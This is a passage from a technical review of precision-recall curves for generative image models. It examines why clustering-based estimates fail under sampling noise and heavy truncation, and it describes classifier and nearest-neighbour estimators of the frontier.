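|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.975 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.92 |

The entry 0.48 uses Poisson counts because the normal approximation is poor when the expected count in a cluster is only one image from each set. For the other entries, the loss depends almost entirely on the ratio k/N. Ten samples per cluster from each set give about 0.82 with either 100 or 1,000 clusters, and 500 per cluster give about 0.975.

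The formula also bounds the loss for imperfect models. By the triangle inequality, the average loss at λ = 1 is at most half the sum of the chance errors in the differences P̂(j) − Q̂(j), and that sum is largest when all clusters are equal in size. Under the normal approximation, noise therefore lowers α(1) by at most √((k − 1)/(πN)) on average, for any P and Q.

Averaging over several runs of k-means, as the released code does, doesn't remove this shortfall, because its expected size is the same in every run.

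Sampling noise lowers the frontier mostly near the diagonal, where precision equals recall. At λ = ½, a cluster loses recall only if it contains more than twice as many real images as generated ones. With 1,000 clusters and 10,000 samples, a perfect model's recall falls by only 0.02 at λ = ½, compared with 0.18 at λ = 1, and its F8 stays above 0.96. The summaries F8 and F1/8 are therefore much less sensitive to sampling noise than the point on the diagonal.

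The extreme values fail in a different way. With 1,000 clusters and 1,000 samples, about 37% of clusters contain no real image, even though the average is one per cluster. Every generated image in those clusters counts as outside the real distribution, so a perfect model gets an extreme precision of about 0.63 instead of 1.

Djolonga and colleagues show both errors on a pair of one-dimensional distributions. Their curves are too optimistic when there are too few bins, and they fluctuate and tend to be pessimistic when there are too few samples. Since the errors have opposite signs, they can cancel, so a clustered curve may be accurate for one model by chance but too high or too low for the next.

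### Tests with a known answer

Simon and colleagues tested the clustering estimate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both P and Q consisted of real photographs from 80 classes, and they shared a known fraction ρ of the classes. The true frontier is therefore a square with maximum precision and recall equal to ρ. With 20 clusters, the estimated curves lay well above these squares, because photographs from different classes fell into the same cluster.

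A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose P and Q share no classes, so there are 160 classes for 20 clusters, and each cluster takes in eight whole classes regardless of which set they come from. The numbers of classes from P and Q in a cluster would then differ by a little over two on average. Precision and recall at λ = 1 would come out at about 0.73, when the true value is 0.

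More clusters would help here, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, but no number they tried worked in their next test. They took P from CelebA, with about 60% women and 40% men, and made Q from women only. The true frontier keeps full precision up to a recall of 0.6 and then drops straight down. Every setting gave a curve that was too smooth, with precision too low or recall too high. Their own estimate, which trains a classifier to separate the two sets, recovered the sharp corner.

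The two proofs help explain the result. Coarse clusters that mix men and women produce recall above 0.6. Merging clusters never lowers the curve, so precision that is too low points to sampling noise. Noise also has its largest effect at the corner, where λ = 1/0.6. There, λP equals Q in every cluster that contains only women, so chance decides which estimate is smaller in each of them.

The embedding probably made the problem worse. Inception was trained to recognise objects, so k-means may group its face embeddings by background, pose or lighting before it separates men from women. In that case, the clusters separate men from women only when k is large, and each cluster then contains few images.

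Simon and colleagues last compared real photographs from the first 40 ImageNet classes with samples from BigGAN, the image generator that Brock and colleagues trained on ImageNet. They again used 20 clusters. The clustered curve showed a large overlap between the real and generated images, but a classifier with a single linear layer separated them easily and gave a much lower curve.

The true frontier is unknown in this case, but the classifier's estimate deserves more trust than the clustered one. If a classifier can separate real from generated images it was not trained on, it has found a real difference in feature space, unless it got lucky on a small test set. With unlimited test data, any error in its curve would make the curve too high, because a better classifier would find more differences and lower it. The clustered curve, which was higher, was therefore almost certainly an overestimate.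 Simon and colleagues point to a cause they had seen before, having more classes than clusters. They also noticed that BigGAN's samples varied little within a class, which the classifier may have detected, but they left the question open. The classifier's success doesn't show how much the difference would matter to a person looking at the images.

### What theory says about k

The error from sampling has a simple bound. Sykes and colleagues prove that the average error in α(λ) is at most

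λ E[TV(P̂, P)] + E[TV(Q̂, Q)].

Their proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also holds for the histograms of a fixed partition. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, show that the summed absolute error of a histogram with k bins and N samples is at most √(k/N) on average. Total variation is half that sum, so together the two results bound the sampling error of α(λ) by

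½(1 + λ)√(k/N).

For 20 clusters and 10,000 samples, the bound at λ = 1 is 0.045. The calculation for a perfect model gave 0.025, so the bound has the right order of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues also ask how k should grow with the number of samples. Their main theorem covers a related curve, which uses Kullback-Leibler divergences between each distribution and mixtures of the two, and a summary of it that they call the frontier integral. For the frontier integral, the total error is at most a constant times

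(√(k/N) + k/N) log N + 1/k,

where the first part is the sampling error and 1/k is the error from coarseness. Leaving out the logarithm, the two parts balance when √(k/N) = 1/k, which gives k³ = N. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a number of bins proportional to N^(1/3). The cube root is 10 for 1,000 samples, 22 for 10,000 and 37 for 50,000. It is tempting to read this as support for the usual 20 clusters, but the theorem does not fix the constant of proportionality, so 5 or 100 clusters would be equally consistent with it.

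The theorem doesn't cover the 2018 frontier directly, because its sampling part assumes that the divergence comes from a function with two continuous derivatives, and min(λP, Q) has a kink where λP = Q. The bound of ½(1 + λ)√(k/N) closes this gap because it needs no derivatives.

The 1/k part also carries over. Suppose we sort all possible outcomes by the ratio of P to Q and cut them into k bins that each hold 1/k of the model's output. For any λ, at most one bin contains both outcomes where λP is larger and outcomes where Q is larger. Only that bin can add error, and it can add at most its share of Q, so precision is off by at most 1/k. Bins with equal shares of P give the same bound for recall.

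The partition is the weak point, because the proof of the 1/k rate uses one that groups outcomes by the ratio of the two densities, and anyone who knew that ratio could compute the frontier without clusters. Liu and colleagues note that their theory does not directly apply to partitions fitted to the data, such as those from k-means. The choice of partition mattered in the CelebA test, where two bins, one for women and one for men, would have given the right curve, but k-means did not find them at any k.

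Liu and colleagues tested the cube-root rule with k-means on normal and heavy-tailed distributions in two dimensions, where they could compute the true value numerically. They compared N^(1/2), N^(1/3), N^(1/4) and N^(1/5) clusters. N^(1/3) was clearly best from 10,000 samples upwards, and for small samples it did about as well as the lower powers. This is good evidence for two dimensions, but nearby points are much more informative there than in the 2,048 dimensions of Inception features. On real images and text, they measured only the sampling error because the true frontier is unknown.

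In practice, the number of clusters is often far above the cube root. *MAUVE* (2021), which describes a score for generated text, uses 500 clusters by default and reports that scores with 100 to 1,000 clusters correlate strongly with one another. This suggests that changing the number of clusters affects the ranking of models less than it affects their scores.

Smoothing also reduces sampling noise. It adds a small constant b to every count, so a cluster with r of N real samples gets (r + b)/(N + kb) instead of r/N. Liu and colleagues suggest b = ½ as a rule of thumb and find that smoothing helps most when k is large relative to N.

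Smoothing improves the 2018 frontier estimate only modestly. With 1,000 clusters and 10,000 samples, b = ½ multiplies every difference between the histograms by 10,000/10,500, so a perfect model's score rises from 0.82 to 0.83. A serious drawback is that smoothing leaves no cluster empty, so extreme precision and extreme recall equal 1 for every model.

### A procedure

No formula gives the right number of clusters, k, for a particular data set and embedding, so reports should show how the curve changes across several values, such as 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. The number of samples, N, should stay the same throughout, and each set should contain as many samples as the data allow. If the curve falls as k rises, finer clusters may be exposing real differences, or each cluster may have too few images, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

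Comparing real data with other real data measures the sampling noise at each k. The evaluator splits the real images at random into two disjoint sets of N, treats one as the model's output, and runs the whole estimate, including the embedding and the clustering. The true frontier is the full unit square, so any shortfall is sampling noise. The five-class case in the 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10 is a comparison of this kind. The baseline must use the same N as the evaluation of the model, since a baseline with 50,000 images would understate the noise in a comparison with 5,000. At λ = 1, the baseline should be near 1 − √((k − 1)/(πN)), or somewhat higher if the clusters are unequal in size. A much lower value suggests a fault, such as a nonrandom split or a difference in how the two sets were processed.

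For example, suppose that with 10,000 samples per set, a model's score at λ = 1 falls from 0.90 with 20 clusters to 0.75 with 100. The real-data baseline falls from 0.975 to 0.94. Noise with 100 clusters can lower the average score by at most 0.056. At least 0.09 of the model's 0.15 drop therefore reflects differences that the coarser clusters hid, provided that repeated runs vary by much less than 0.09.

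The difference between 1 and the baseline should not be added to the model's score as a correction. Noise is greatest when P = Q, so this would usually add too much, and it would raise a poor model's score as much as a good one's.

The baseline also can't reveal coarse clusters, because two sets of real images match however coarse the clusters are. With a single cluster, the baseline is exactly 1. To detect coarseness, users need a comparison whose true frontier is known and falls short of the full square, as in the tests by Simon and colleagues. If the data have labels, the earlier check for swapped precision and recall, which leaves some classes out of one set, also shows whether the curve reaches the right corner at the chosen k. The removed classes should resemble the omissions that matter in the application, since clusters that separate cats from lorries may still mix men and women.

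Finally, the whole procedure should be repeated with different random seeds. Each repetition should use a new seed for k-means, new samples from the model and, where there are enough real images, a new subset of them. Sykes and colleagues repeated the sampling 100 times for each sample size with pairs of Gaussians in 64 dimensions, using estimators based on nearest neighbours and kernels. They concluded that 10,000 samples reduce the variation enough for reliable comparisons between curves. Their estimators had a similar spread but different average errors, so close agreement between repetitions is not evidence that a curve is accurate.

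## Why the clustering estimate fails on packed samples

The checks in the previous section compare photographs with other photographs, nearly all of which differ clearly from one another. But after mode collapse or heavy truncation, a generator can produce thousands of nearly identical images, whose embeddings lie packed together in a tiny part of feature space. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) found in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* that in such cases the clustering estimate can give the lowest precision to the generator with the best images.

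### The evidence from face generators

Their main test used StyleGAN, the face generator with the truncation setting ψ described earlier, trained on the FFHQ collection of face photographs. They chose four setups with different amounts of truncation and training. For the clustering estimate, they used 20 clusters, with F1/8 as the precision score and F8 as the recall score.

| Setup | What the images look like | Clustering estimate | FID |
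|---|---|---|---|
| A (heavy truncation) | High quality, but very alike in pose, colour and background | Lowest precision of the four | Poor |
| B | More varied, with slightly lower quality | Almost perfect | About the same as D |
| C | More varied still, with hats and sunglasses, but some distorted faces | Almost perfect | Best |
| D | Varied, but nearly all of low quality | Almost perfect | About the same as B |

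D scores higher than A on F1/8, even though nearly all of D's images are broken. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues instead proposed improved precision and recall (IPR), which counts a generated image as realistic if it lies close enough to some real image. IPR precision fell from A to D, in line with how the images look.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected these setups to illustrate how the metrics behave, so the comparison doesn't show how often the failure occurs. In a second, more systematic test, they varied ψ in a single StyleGAN generator from 0 (full truncation) to 1 (no truncation). Researchers generally agree that truncation trades variety for quality, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expected precision to fall and recall to rise as ψ increased. IPR followed this pattern. Under the clustering estimate, precision and recall both rose, to values the team considered too high.

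Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on BigGAN in *Evaluating Generative Models Using Divergence Frontiers*, the first version of their 2020 paper. They raised the truncation threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, which reduces truncation. They too expected precision to fall and recall to rise, but the clustering scores for both again moved in the same direction. They write that truncation seems to improve both scores, which agrees with the StyleGAN result only if by "truncation" they mean raising the threshold.

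The BigGAN test is weaker evidence about the standard procedure because it used 50,000 generated images per class and only 1,300 real ones. If Djolonga and colleagues clustered these sets without balancing them, 97% of the points were generated, and k-means would have put most of its centres among them. This makes clusters without real images more likely.

Missing modes alone don't cause the failure. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tested both metrics on a two-dimensional mixture of ten Gaussian clouds, with real data in five of them and simulated generators that covered between one and ten. The clustering method gave nearly the right values, apart from artefacts of k-means. But even the narrowest of these generators covered a fifth of the data and spread its samples over a whole cloud, while a heavily truncated face generator covers far less.

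### How packing lowers the precision score

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this failure. Suppose an evaluator pools 10,000 real faces with 10,000 generated with heavy truncation, so that half of all the points lie in one small clump. K-means will almost certainly place one centre in the clump, because that brings half the points very close to their nearest centre. A second centre there would reduce those distances very little, so the other 19 centres spread out among the real faces.

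A real face joins the clump's cluster only if it is nearer to the clump than to any of those 19 centres. Few real faces, perhaps none, may meet this condition. If none do, the real histogram has an empty bar where the generated histogram has all its mass. The estimated frontier then shrinks to the origin, giving a precision of zero even if every generated face could pass for a photograph.

The evidence for this account is indirect because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not report how many real images fall in each cluster. Anyone running the clustering estimate on truncated samples can check these counts by printing the two histograms before computing the curve.

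They add that using fewer clusters would underestimate precision less but overestimate recall. If the real images divide equally among k clusters and all the generated images fall into one of them, that cluster holds 1/k of the real images, so the estimated frontier is a rectangle with precision 1 and recall 1/k.

| Clusters | Real images in the packed cluster | F1/8 (precision) | F8 (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
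| 2 | 50% | 0.985 | 0.504 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.942 | 0.202 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.774 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.396 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.001 |

Suppose the faces in the clump match only 0.1% of the data. With two clusters, the precision score is close to 1, as it should be for realistic faces, but the recall score is about 500 times too high. With 1,000 clusters, the recall score is right, but the precision score is close to zero. No number of clusters makes both scores accurate.

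The clustering estimate ranks the setups wrongly because it scores A too low and D too high, and packing explains only A's score. Setup D probably benefits from coarse clusters, because distorted faces that are grouped with real ones count as matches. F1/8 also stays close to 1 when a model produces the right kinds of image in the wrong proportions, so the remaining differences between the histograms would barely lower it. Using fewer clusters would raise A's score but would not lower D's.

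Possible causes of the low score for packed samples are too few real images, the use of F1/8 as a summary, and the definition of the frontier. Each calls for a different remedy. The figures below are worked illustrations, not measurements of StyleGAN.

### Too few real images

Suppose the generated faces all lie in a region that holds 0.001% of the real distribution, or one real face in 100,000. The probability that a sample of 10,000 real images contains none from this region is

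(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So about 90% of the time, the evaluator would see no real image there, even though the data distribution includes such faces. With 50,000 real images, the chance of seeing none is still 61%. The evaluator would need about 230,000 real images for a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation assumes that the cluster is no larger than the clump. But k-means places the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centres, so the clump's cluster extends well beyond the clump and may include real faces that don't look much like the generated ones. Clusters with no real faces are therefore probably rarer than the calculation suggests, particularly with only 20 clusters.

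A cluster with no real images also affects extreme precision and F1/8 very differently. If all 10,000 generated images fall into such a cluster, both scores are 0. Moving a single real image into it raises extreme precision to 1, but raises F1/8 only to 0.006. F1/8 reaches 0.9 only when the cluster contains about 1,216 of the 10,000 real images, or 12%.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reported F1/8, so a cluster with no real faces is not necessary to explain their result. A cluster with a few dozen real faces would have produced nearly the same low score. Sajjadi and colleagues anticipated this when they described the method, warning that "producing samples in clusters without many real samples will hurt precision".

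### A precision score that depends on recall

F1/8 would be low for a packed model even if the evaluator knew P and Q exactly. Suppose a model's images all fall in a region that holds a share r of the data, and the model matches the data perfectly within that region. Its images are as realistic as the data, but they cover none of the data outside the region. The exact frontier is then a rectangle with precision 1 and recall r.

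F_b increases with both precision and recall, so its maximum is at the corner of this rectangle. Setting b = 1/8, α = 1 and β = r in the formula for F_b gives

F1/8 = 65r / (1 + 64r).

For r = 0.05, this is 3.25/4.2, or about 0.77. For r = 0.01, it is 0.65/1.64, or about 0.40. For r = 0.001, it is 0.065/1.064, or about 0.06. These match the table's values for 20, 100 and 1,000 clusters, although this calculation uses no clusters and has no sampling noise.

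F1/8 is a harmonic mean, so a very small value can pull it down however little weight that value has. Precision has 64 times the weight of recall, so recall hardly matters as long as it is well above 1/64, or 1.6%. Below that level recall dominates, and F1/8 is roughly 65 times the recall. The score was meant to summarise the precision end of the curve, and it probably did for most of the models in the 2018 experiments, but truncation can lower a generator's recall so far that the score mainly reflects recall instead.

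F1/8 can therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when both are known exactly. If half of a model's images are unlike any real ones and the other half match the data's proportions, its exact frontier has precision 0.5 and recall 1, and its F1/8 is 0.50. The model that produces only realistic images but covers 1% of the data scores 0.40.

The odd result of the truncation sweep can arise in the same way. Suppose a generator, again with rectangular frontiers, has precision 1 and recall 0.01 under heavy truncation, and precision 0.7 and recall 0.5 without truncation. Removing truncation lowers its true maximum precision by 0.3 but raises F1/8 from 0.40 to 0.70.

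An experiment by Sykes and colleagues supports this explanation. They repeated the sweep with StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator, and estimated whole frontiers with nearest neighbours instead of clusters. They tried four embeddings, including one from a network with random weights. Extreme precision under heavy truncation depended on the estimator and stayed high with IPR. The F scores behaved the same way for every embedding and estimator, including the curve they built from IPR. So a heavily truncated generator can get a low F score even when the estimator doesn't use k-means.

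Unlike F1/8, extreme precision computed from the clustered histograms would not depend on recall, but a single stray real face could change it from 0 to 1. For setup D, it would be 1 if each of the 20 clusters contained at least one real face, however distorted the generated faces were.

### A definition based on relative densities

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues see a deeper problem than the choice of summary. They trace the failure to the method's reliance on relative densities, meaning that it compares how much probability P and Q put in the same place. For the model that covers a share r of the data, precision along the exact frontier is

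α(λ) = min(λr, 1).

With r = 0.01, precision is 0.01 at λ = 1 and 0.1 at λ = 10, and it reaches 1 only at λ = 100. At λ = 1, 99% of the output counts as surplus because the model puts 100 times as much probability in the region as the data do. At λ = 100, none of it does. The frontier includes both readings of the model, just as it includes both "too many ones" and "too few sevens" for a model that produces digits in the wrong proportions.

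More images or better clusters would not change this, because it follows from the definition, not from estimation error. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues object that a whole range of values leaves it unclear which one to use. They use only the extreme values of precision and recall, which they argue are enough to separate quality from coverage.

They also point out that the nearest-neighbour two-sample test that Lopez-Paz and Oquab proposed has the same difficulty with packed samples. The test classifies each image as real or generated based on its neighbours. A packed image's neighbours are nearly all generated, so the image is easy to identify as generated, however realistic it is. This is the correct result for a two-sample test, since P and Q differ, and is a problem only for someone who wants to know whether the individual images are good.

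### Should a collapsed model have high precision?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues treat precision as a property of individual images. A generated face counts toward precision if it falls within the range of real faces, no matter how many similar faces the model has already produced. As ψ approaches 0, they expect precision to approach 1 and recall to approach 0, so the lack of variety lowers only recall.

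Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, build a test on the same principle. They started with a comparison set of CIFAR-10 photographs from all ten classes and gradually replaced the images from nine classes with more images from the tenth, leaving the real set unchanged. Since every image in the comparison set was still a CIFAR-10 photograph, they held that a fidelity (realism) score should stay near its maximum, and they counted it as a fault when two metrics fell. By this standard F1/8 would also fail slightly, since an exact frontier with precision 1 and recall 0.1 scores 0.88. The test is much milder than a generator's collapse, though, because photographs from a single class still differ a great deal.

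High precision of this kind is easy to produce artificially, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found when they compared ways of truncating StyleGAN. One way was to replace a random subset of the generator's internal vectors with the average vector. If 60% of a generator's faces are realistic and half of its outputs become the average face, precision rises to 80%, although the generator has not learned to make better faces. They write that the usual method, which moves every vector towards the average, also works by "artificially inflating precision". When they used FID in place of recall, both methods looked considerably worse than one that moves only the outlying vectors. So they don't regard high precision alone as a sign of a good model, and recommend reporting it with recall and FID.

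Sykes and colleagues argue that a model which always produces the same image should have a precision of zero. They start from the usual formula for extreme precision, Q(supp P), and call a set A a support of P if P puts no probability outside it. By this definition, a continuous distribution has many supports. If we remove a single image x from A, the remaining set is still a support, because P gives any one image probability zero. But if the model produces only x, the removal changes Q(A) from 1 to 0. The formula therefore gives two different answers, depending on which support we choose.

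The frontier itself has only one answer. For any set A, min(λP, Q) is at most λP outside A and at most Q inside it, so

α(λ) ≤ λP(outside A) + Q(A),

and the best choice of A makes the two sides equal. As λ grows, any set that leaves out some of the data's probability becomes too expensive. Extreme precision is therefore the smallest value of Q(A) among all the supports of P. For a model that produces only x, this is 0.

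Sykes and colleagues state the result using the co-support, a set A that meets two conditions. P and Q must share no probability outside A, and any part of A with probability zero under one must also have probability zero under the other. Extreme precision is Q(cosupp(P, Q)). With finitely many outcomes, the co-support is the set of outcomes that both distributions can produce, and the two formulas agree.

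In the earlier example of a dog picture judged against white noise, the co-support is empty, so the corrected formula gives the sensible answer of 0. If a little noise is added to the dog picture, both formulas give 1, so the correction handles exact collapse but not near-collapse.

This limits how far their argument applies to truncation. StyleGAN2, as they ran it, returns exactly one image at ψ = 0, so extreme precision there is 0 by their definition. The original StyleGAN, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used, also adds random noise inside the network, so its faces still vary slightly at ψ = 0. That is closer to the dog with added noise. If P and Q are both bell curves, extreme precision is 1 however narrow Q is, and drops to 0 only when Q's width is exactly zero. An estimate that declines smoothly as Q narrows may be useful for detecting collapse, but it is not an accurate estimate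 of extreme precision.

Sykes and colleagues (2024) criticise other researchers on similar grounds. Researchers have praised estimates of extreme precision for falling as two Gaussians move apart, but the true value stays at 1. The estimates look sensible only because an estimation error offsets a weakness in extreme precision itself. The same reasoning applies to a near-zero estimate for a generator that has almost collapsed but still has some spread.

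The dog example also differs from the face generator in that a dog is obviously a bad sample of white noise, while the average face is a plausible face. The example is a strong objection to measuring quality by support alone, because a support can include images that the data would practically never produce. It is a weaker argument for the claim that realistic faces should lose precision because they are all alike.

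Sykes and colleagues credit the 2020 paper by Djolonga and colleagues with the view that precision should fall to zero under collapse. The first version of that paper, from 2019, doesn't support this attribution. In it, Djolonga and colleagues object to scores based on support, as Sykes and colleagues do, because any two distributions with the same support get perfect precision and recall even if they put their mass in different places. But they expect precision to be highest when truncation is strongest, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do. They attribute the opposite result to the clustering step, and write that IPR correctly identifies the expected behaviour despite its fundamental issues.

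Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measure the chance that an image drawn at random from the model could have come from the data, while Sykes and colleagues measure how far the model's whole output distribution overlaps with the data distribution. Someone who sees one face from setup A may have no reason to doubt it, but someone who sees a hundred will notice that they are nearly the same. The first measure is therefore more relevant to a designer who needs a single convincing portrait, and the second to a researcher who wants to train another model on 10,000 generated faces.

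## Estimating the whole curve without clusters

A user can estimate the frontier without clustering the samples. By the earlier argument about collapsed models, α(λ) is the minimum of λP(outside A) + Q(A) over all sets A. If A is the set of images that a classifier labels as real, this sum is a weighted sum of the classifier's two error rates, which the user can measure on samples.

### The frontier as a classification problem

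Simon and colleagues turned this idea into an estimator in 2019. Their classifier acts as a detector of generated images. Its false positive rate, fpr, is the share of real images that it flags as generated. Its false negative rate, fnr, is the share of generated images that it passes as real. In these terms,

α(λ) = min (λ · fpr + fnr),

where the minimum runs over all possible classifiers, and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ as before.

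The proof minimizes the total separately at each outcome ω. Flagging ω as generated adds λP(ω) to the total, because every real sample there becomes a false positive. Passing ω as real adds Q(ω), because every generated sample there becomes a false negative. The smaller of the two is min(λP(ω), Q(ω)), and summing it over all outcomes gives α(λ). The best classifier therefore passes ω as real when λP(ω) is at least Q(ω), and flags it otherwise.

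In the four-outcome example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and Q = (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3). At λ = 1, the best classifier passes the second and third outcomes as real and flags the others. Its fpr of 0.5 and fnr of 0.1 give the correct precision, 0.6. If it also passed the first outcome, fpr would fall to 0 but fnr would rise to 0.7, and the estimate would be 0.7. At λ = 2, false positives count twice as much, so passing the first outcome is the right decision and 0.7 is the correct precision.

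Each wrong decision replaces the smaller of λP(ω) and Q(ω) with the larger, which adds |λP(ω) − Q(ω)| to the total. An imperfect classifier can therefore only raise the curve, and its mistakes raise it most where λP and Q differ most. A low curve is good evidence that the data and the model's output differ, but a high curve may only mean that the classifier is weak.

Coarse clusters raise the curve for the same reason. With unlimited samples, the clustering estimate equals the minimum over classifiers that give every image in a cluster the same label. Allowing the classifier to label images in the same cluster differently removes that restriction.

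### ROC curves and the mode collapse region

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector's errors trade off as its threshold moves. Here it plots 1 − fnr, the share of generated images that the detector catches, against fpr. Rearranging the identity gives

1 − α(λ) = max ((1 − fnr) − λ · fpr).

On the plot, the line of slope λ that just touches the best possible ROC curve from above meets the vertical axis at a height of 1 − α(λ).

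Lin and co-authors had already introduced a closely related object in 2018 to study PacGAN, a GAN whose discriminator takes several samples at once as input. Their "mode collapse region" contains a pair (ε, δ), with ε below δ, if some set of outcomes makes up at least a share δ of the data but at most a share ε of the model's output. In the four-outcome example, the region contains (0, 0.2) because the third outcome makes up 20% of the data and none of the output. It also contains (0.1, 0.5) because the second and third outcomes together make up half the data and a tenth of the output.

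Simon and colleagues showed that the upper boundary of this region is an ROC curve for the best possible classifiers. If the set contains the images the detector classifies as real, then ε is fnr and δ is 1 − fpr, so the boundary is the ROC curve above with its axes reflected.

Siry and colleagues worked out how to convert one curve into the other. Let F(t) be the smallest share of the model's output that any region can hold while containing at least a share t of the data. Then

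α(λ) = min over t of F(t) + λ(1 − t), and F(t) = max over λ of α(λ) − λ(1 − t).

In the example, F(0.2) = 0, F(0.5) = 0.1 and F(1) = 0.7. If the classifier may decide at random within an outcome, straight lines connect these points. The last two lines have slopes of 1/3 and 1.2, which are the values of λ at the frontier's two corners. At λ = 1, the three points give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and the smallest is again 0.6.

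The two curves therefore contain the same information, but the mode collapse region shows directly how much of the data the model underrepresents, while the frontier treats missing data and output unlike the data in the same way.

### The 2019 algorithm

Nobody knows the best classifier for real images, so Simon and colleagues train one:

1. Pair N real images with N generated ones. For each pair, a coin flip sends one image to the training set and the other to the test set.
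2. Train a classifier to give each image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that look real.
3. Use each score that occurs in the test set as a threshold t. At that threshold, fpr is the share of real test images scoring below t, and fnr is the share of generated test images scoring t or more.
4. For each λ, take the smallest value of λ · fpr + fnr over all thresholds as α(λ), and divide it by λ to get β(λ).

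Each threshold defines a classifier that overstates the curve, so the smallest value is the best available estimate. The published algorithm trains only once and changes the threshold, although Sykes and colleagues describe the method as needing a new classifier for each point of the curve.

The separate test set is essential because a classifier that had memorised its training images would make no mistakes on them, and the curve would shrink to the origin even for a perfect model. On new images, its mistakes at a fixed threshold fairly represent those it would make in general. Choosing the best threshold on the test set brings back a little of the problem, since some thresholds suit those images by luck. The estimate is therefore an upper bound only up to sampling noise.

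In most of their experiments, Simon and colleagues used the median of ten linear classifiers on embeddings as the classifier. They found this sufficient, but note that any more sophisticated classifier would also work.

They applied it to three GANs trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution collection of celebrity faces: Progressive GAN (FID 25.23), a residual network by Mescheder and co-authors (27.61), and the older DCGAN (67.84). Each comparison used the face-recognition embedding described earlier, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, 900 of each for training and 100 for testing. Progressive GAN had high precision overall, with a maximum of 1.0. DCGAN's precision was low, which fits its visibly unrealistic faces. All three models had higher recall than precision.

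These samples are too small for the curves alone to separate models of similar quality. With 100 test images per set, the standard error at λ = 1 can be as large as 0.07. At λ = 10, flagging one more real image adds 0.1 to the estimate. A maximum precision of 1.0 requires only a single real test image that scores no higher than any generated one. The gap between Progressive GAN and DCGAN is believable because the pictures support it.

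*Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) applies the method to an ensemble of generators that differ only in their random initialisation. It interpolates their curves onto a common grid of recall values and measures how much precision varies at each value. This helps check whether a difference between two models exceeds the variation between training runs, although the measured variation also includes noise from the estimator.

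### Discriminators and the PR-divergence

A GAN already contains a classifier, its discriminator. Verine and colleagues used it both to estimate points on the frontier and to train generators for a chosen balance of precision and recall. For each λ they define the PR-divergence, which measures how far the model falls short of a perfect one:

D_λ = min(1, λ) − α(λ).

It is the f-divergence with f(u) = max(λu, 1) − max(λ, 1), where u is the ratio of the data's density to the model's.

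Training a discriminator directly on this divergence works badly because the ideal discriminator takes only two values, and a network that approximates it gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from. Verine and colleagues therefore train the discriminator on an easier divergence, convert its output into an estimate of the density ratio, and put that estimate into the formula for D_λ. If they train on the χ² divergence, their general error bound becomes λ√ε, where ε is how far the discriminator falls short of the best value of its own training objective. In practice ε is unknown. Unlike a count of mistakes on new images, the estimate of D_λ can be too large or too small, depending on how the density ratio is wrong.

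As a training method, it changes recall more reliably than precision. An ordinary BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10 had a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 65.7%, measured with IPR. Training with λ = 0.1 raised recall to 74.6% but lowered precision to 81.8%. Only the most extreme setting, λ = 20, improved precision, to 90.0%, and it reduced recall to 21.8%.

A discriminator can also filter a trained generator's output. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a user generates K images for every one kept and chooses optimally which to keep, precision at any given recall rises K-fold, up to a maximum of 1. The theorem assumes that the filter uses the exact density ratio, which a real discriminator only approximates.

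### Nearest neighbours and kernels

Sykes and colleagues (2025) keep the identity but replace the trained network with simple rules that need no training. To classify an image z, their nearest-neighbour rule finds the k closest images in a pool of real and generated ones. It passes z as real if

γ × (number of real neighbours) ≥ number of generated neighbours.

The weight γ serves as the threshold. For each λ, the estimate of α(λ) is the smallest value of λ · fpr + fnr over all γ. The kernel rule makes the same comparison but counts every image within a fixed distance of z.

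They also build curves from two existing metrics, IPR and coverage. IPR draws a ball around each sample that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. The IPR-based rule compares the number of balls around real samples that contain z with the number around generated samples that do. Coverage is a nearest-neighbour metric from 2020. Its rule counts the real images that are closer to z than z's k-th nearest generated image, and compares this with the same count after swapping the two sets.

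Half the samples serve as the pool of neighbours and the other half as test images. Without this split, every test image would be its own nearest neighbour and vote for its own correct label. The classifier would then make too few mistakes, and the curve would come out too low. This extra vote matters a great deal when k = 4 but very little when k = 100. Sykes and colleagues set k to √n, where n is the number of samples per set, so 10,000 samples give k = 100. They also include the two trivial rules that label everything real or everything generated, which keep the estimated precision from rising above 1.

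### What the theory guarantees

Sykes and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour curve with a split is consistent. If k grows without limit as the number N of samples grows, but k/N shrinks to zero, the average estimate of α(λ) converges to the true value. The choice k = √N meets both conditions. The theorem does not establish how fast the estimate converges.

No speed could hold for every P and Q, so a rate needs assumptions. For an estimate based on kernels, Sykes and colleagues assume that the tails of both distributions are no heavier than a Gaussian's and that the densities do not vary too sharply. Two errors then compete. Smoothing over balls of radius σ blurs each density, with an error proportional to σ. Small balls contain few samples, which causes a sampling error proportional to 1/(√N σ^(d/2)) in d dimensions. The errors balance when σ is proportional to N^(−1/(2+d)), and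 the average error in α(λ) is then at most

C(λ + 1) N^(−1/(2+d)),

where C depends on the dimension and the assumptions but not on N.

To halve this bound, a user must multiply N by some factor M with M^(−1/(2+d)) = ½, which means M = 2^(2+d).

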